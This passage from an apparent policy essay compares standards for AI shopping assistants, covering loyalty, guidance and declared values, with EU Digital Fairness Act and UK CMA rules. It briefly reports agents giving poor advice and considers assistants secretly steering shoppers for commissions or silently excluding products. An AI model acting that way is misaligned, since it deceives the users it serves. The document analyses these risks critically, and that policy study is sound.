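Consumer Reports and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab run a joint project, Loyal Agents, on how to build and evaluate AI agents that put the consumer's interests first. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues argue in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* that such agents could suit people's preferences while respecting their privacy and autonomy better than today's recommendation systems do. Evaluation will be essential because telling an agent to be loyal can backfire, as it did with GPT-5.1 in Wu and colleagues'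 flight experiment.

### Benevolent guidance

Britain's workplace pensions are an example of acceptable steering. A law phased in from 2012 requires employers to enrol most of their workers in a pension, and workers can opt out. Many people who would never have filled in a form to join now save for retirement. Parliament chose the goal in public, and neither the employer nor the pension company could have decided alone that workers ought to save more.

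A standard of benevolent guidance would let an assistant steer people for their own benefit. It would be most useful to people who ask for help and don't know what to look for. For example, an assistant that ranks the longer-lasting wool jacket first could save money for a user who hadn't thought about durability. Sunstein's choice engines work on this principle.

The main danger is that the company that steers the user also chooses the goal. With a 5% commission, it would earn $12 on the $240 wool jacket and $6 on the $120 down one. It can sincerely describe wool as the better long-term buy, and both the user and the company's own staff may be unable to tell whether durability or the commission led to that advice.

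Defenders of guidance can answer this by limiting who sets the goal. The user could set it, for example by asking the assistant to keep their spending down over the next ten years, or a legislature could, as with pensions. If the developer proposes the goal, the guidance should stop as soon as the user objects, and the developer shouldn't earn more from the option it recommends. Regulators could also ask for evidence that the guidance works, since a developer that steers people towards durable jackets should know how long they last.

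These limits mostly rule out steering for the sake of geese, unless the user or a legislature has asked for it.

### Declared values and the freedom to leave

Customers of a kosher butcher know it doesn't sell pork. Readers of a left-wing newspaper know roughly what its editorials will recommend, and investors in an ethical fund can read which investments it excludes. Such businesses may hold strong commitments because people know about those commitments and can go elsewhere.

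The same standard would let one company build a vegan assistant and another build one that selects products only by price. Nobody would have to settle how much a goose's suffering counts, since shoppers could choose the assistant whose policy they prefer. Developers could also act on their conscience, which the neutral display standard forbids and the loyalty standard permits only within limits. As with consent, the declaration would have to be specific enough for shoppers to know whether the assistant will leave out down jackets.

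This standard depends on competition, and early figures on agent purchases aren't encouraging. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the squares. Forter's Thanksgiving figures for Muse, Grok and ChatGPT give:

53² + 19² + 18² = 3,494

American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index as highly concentrated. The figures here cover only one week's orders in a new market, so they are weak evidence about the next few years. Meta had introduced Muse only that September, so a newcomer can evidently take the lead within months. But Meta already had billions of users on its other services, and a small company with a vegan assistant would not.

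Having several brands of shopping service to choose from helps only if they differ. Suppose each developer has a 30% chance of deciding to exclude products made with down. If five developers decide independently, the chance that all of them exclude these products is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. With two developers, it is 9%. But if five services run on the same underlying model and inherit its exclusion, the chance that all five exclude them is 30%. Counting brands would therefore overstate shoppers' choice.

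The effort of switching also limits what competition can correct. If a user needs two hours to teach a new assistant their sizes, allergies and tastes, and values that time at $20 an hour, the old assistant can cost them up to $40 before switching is worthwhile, assuming they notice the loss.

Law and technology could lower these barriers, for example by letting shoppers carry their preferences from one agent to another. New agents also need access to shops. In August 2026, an American appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). On the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal anti-hacking law. The ruling makes it harder for a large retailer to use that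 law to keep rival agents out, although the retailer can still try to block them by technical means.

Declared values are a good standard for a small assistant that people deliberately choose, but a poor one for an assistant that comes with everybody's phone or that an employer requires. A fair rule could become stricter as a company grows, as the Digital Markets Act does. A vegan start-up could then exclude leather outright, while a dominant assistant could only exclude it by default.

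### How the standards treat three shortlists

The user who wants a cheap, warm jacket and hasn't mentioned animals should see down first and synthetic second. The table shows whether each standard would allow three changes to that list: a commission replaces synthetic with wool, a welfare weight of 0.5 puts synthetic ahead of down, or the developer removes down altogether.

| Standard | Commission (down, wool) | Welfare weight (synthetic, down) | Exclusion (synthetic, wool) |
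|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral display | No | Yes, if it applies to every jacket | No |
| Loyalty | Only with the user's informed consent | Only as a guess about the user's wishes | Only as an open refusal |
| Benevolent guidance | No | Only if the user or a legislature set the goal | No |
| Declared values | Yes, if declared | Yes, if declared | Yes, if declared |

All four standards condemn a secret commission and a secret exclusion. A developer therefore can't excuse either by pointing out that ethicists disagree.

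The standards differ on the welfare weight. Neutral display in the airline sense would allow it, because a weight that applies equally to every jacket doesn't favour any seller by name. It would do so even if the developer kept the weight secret and ignored users who said that animals don't matter. A rule against self-preferencing therefore doesn't protect users from a developer's moral views.

The standards also differ on whether an assistant may openly refuse to recommend down jackets. Neutral display forbids it because the makers of those jackets can't compete. Benevolent guidance forbids it because the user can't opt out. Loyalty can allow it, since a lawyer may decline a case for reasons of conscience but may not take the case and secretly lose it on purpose. A loyal assistant that won't recommend down should say so before the user relies on its list.

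Loyalty is the best general rule for an assistant that presents itself as the user's adviser. It covers every stage at which bias can enter, and it holds the company to the role that persuaded people to trust it. It also leaves some room for the other standards. A developer can guide users with defaults they can override, and it can openly decline to sell certain things. It can also use its own values to choose between two jackets that would suit the user equally well, because the user gives up nothing.

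Requiring loyalty to the shopper would be too much to ask of every seller. An airline's own assistant need only be honest about that airline's flights. Companies such as Amazon are harder cases because their assistants offer comparisons and advice inside a shop. A company that invites people to treat its recommendations as impartial should meet the standard for impartial advice. A neutrality rule would also be useful for companies that rank their own products, because outsiders can test it by swapping names and checking whether the ranking changes.

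An assistant's loyalty would be hard to enforce because nobody can observe it directly and audits would miss small failures. But even a rule that catches only commissions and hidden exclusions would address the practices that cannot be justified under any of the four standards.

### The European Union's proposed Digital Fairness Act

European consumer law may soon contain something close to a duty of loyalty for agents that buy things. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add new rules for digital markets. The proposal aims, among other things, to reduce harm to consumers from problematic digital practices (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It isn't law yet, and the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness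 Act*, 2026).

Article 26 covers companies that offer consumers software able to make contracts for them, including both shops' own buying agents and independent ones. When people first use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, confirm only some based on criteria such as a maximum price, or let the agent buy without asking. They could change this setting at any time. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that the rules would still apply to an agent whose user approves every purchase.

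The clause that matters most for developer values concerns conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation, even if the user had told it to buy without asking. In Legal 500, the lawyers Barry Scannell and Laura Casey call this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification".

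This duty is weaker than a trustee's. Suppose a shopper lets an agent buy a jacket on its own, and the maker of a wool jacket pays the agent's provider. Before buying, the agent would have to disclose the payment and ask for the shopper's approval. It could still propose wool, whereas an agent loyal to the shopper would have proposed down. Many shoppers would probably agree to the wool jacket, given how readily people in Yan's experiment approved actions they hadn't requested.

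The disclosure clause may do more good through its effect on companies. An agent that repeatedly stops to disclose commissions is less convenient than one that has none to disclose, so some providers may give up commissions. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, disclosure similarly led advisers to avoid conflicts of interest when they could.

A welfare weight or an exclusion would not trigger the clause if nobody had paid for it and the provider had no conflict with the merchant. An assistant that only writes a shortlist also seems to fall outside Article 26, because it doesn't make contracts. Article 10 could still apply, since it would forbid any company to run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The general ban on misleading omissions would also remain. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether dropping the down jacket without telling the shopper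 breaks either rule.

Specialists' first reactions are mixed. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the law professor Christoph Busch welcomes the rules on buying agents because they fill a gap in existing law. The Commission's impact assessment draws on his work, so he isn't a detached judge. In 2025 he had already urged the EU to bring AI agents into the Act, according to *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) think closer study is needed of whether the proposal protects people well enough where AI agents are involved.

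Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal as a whole leaves too much responsibility with users. Article 26 is open to the same criticism, because the user has to choose the right setting, read the disclosure and turn down the purchase, while the company may keep taking the commission.

If the Act passes in its present form, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force. Busch and colleagues' commentary cites a timetable under which the whole Act would be binding by 2030 at the latest. Buying agents will probably have changed a great deal by then.

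### British guidance on AI agents

Britain is relying on existing consumer law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces it, advises businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a comparison service that uses an agent to find customers the cheapest matching deals. The service should disclose how much of the market the agent looked at, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers.

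That example comes closer than most existing rules to making companies reveal omissions. A service that removed every down jacket before ranking the rest would struggle to describe its coverage honestly without mentioning the removal. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the law behind it is, and the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

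According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, a CMA research paper warns that AI agents may be designed to pursue commercial goals at the consumer's expense, and that people may delegate purchases they can then no longer easily scrutinise.

When Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers of personal agents must act in good faith and put their customers' interests "at the heart of design". It also said that users must be able to easily control what an agent can access and how far it can act alone. After talks with the regulator, Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. The CMA is still reviewing how Muse works in practice.

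The legal duty is to treat customers fairly and not mislead them, although the language about their interests sounds like loyalty. A British assistant that openly earned commission on wool jackets could probably meet the legal duty and still recommend more of them than a loyal adviser would. The CMA also puts some of the burden on users by encouraging them to check their settings regularly.

Several regulators share responsibility for these agents. The DRCF (2026), a forum of the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications, wrote to ministers in November about what it expects from companies launching them. Financial products need separate attention because Article 26 of the EU proposal excludes financial services, and some of the worst advice in Wu and colleagues' experiments was about payday loans. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates these products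 in Britain, and its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.
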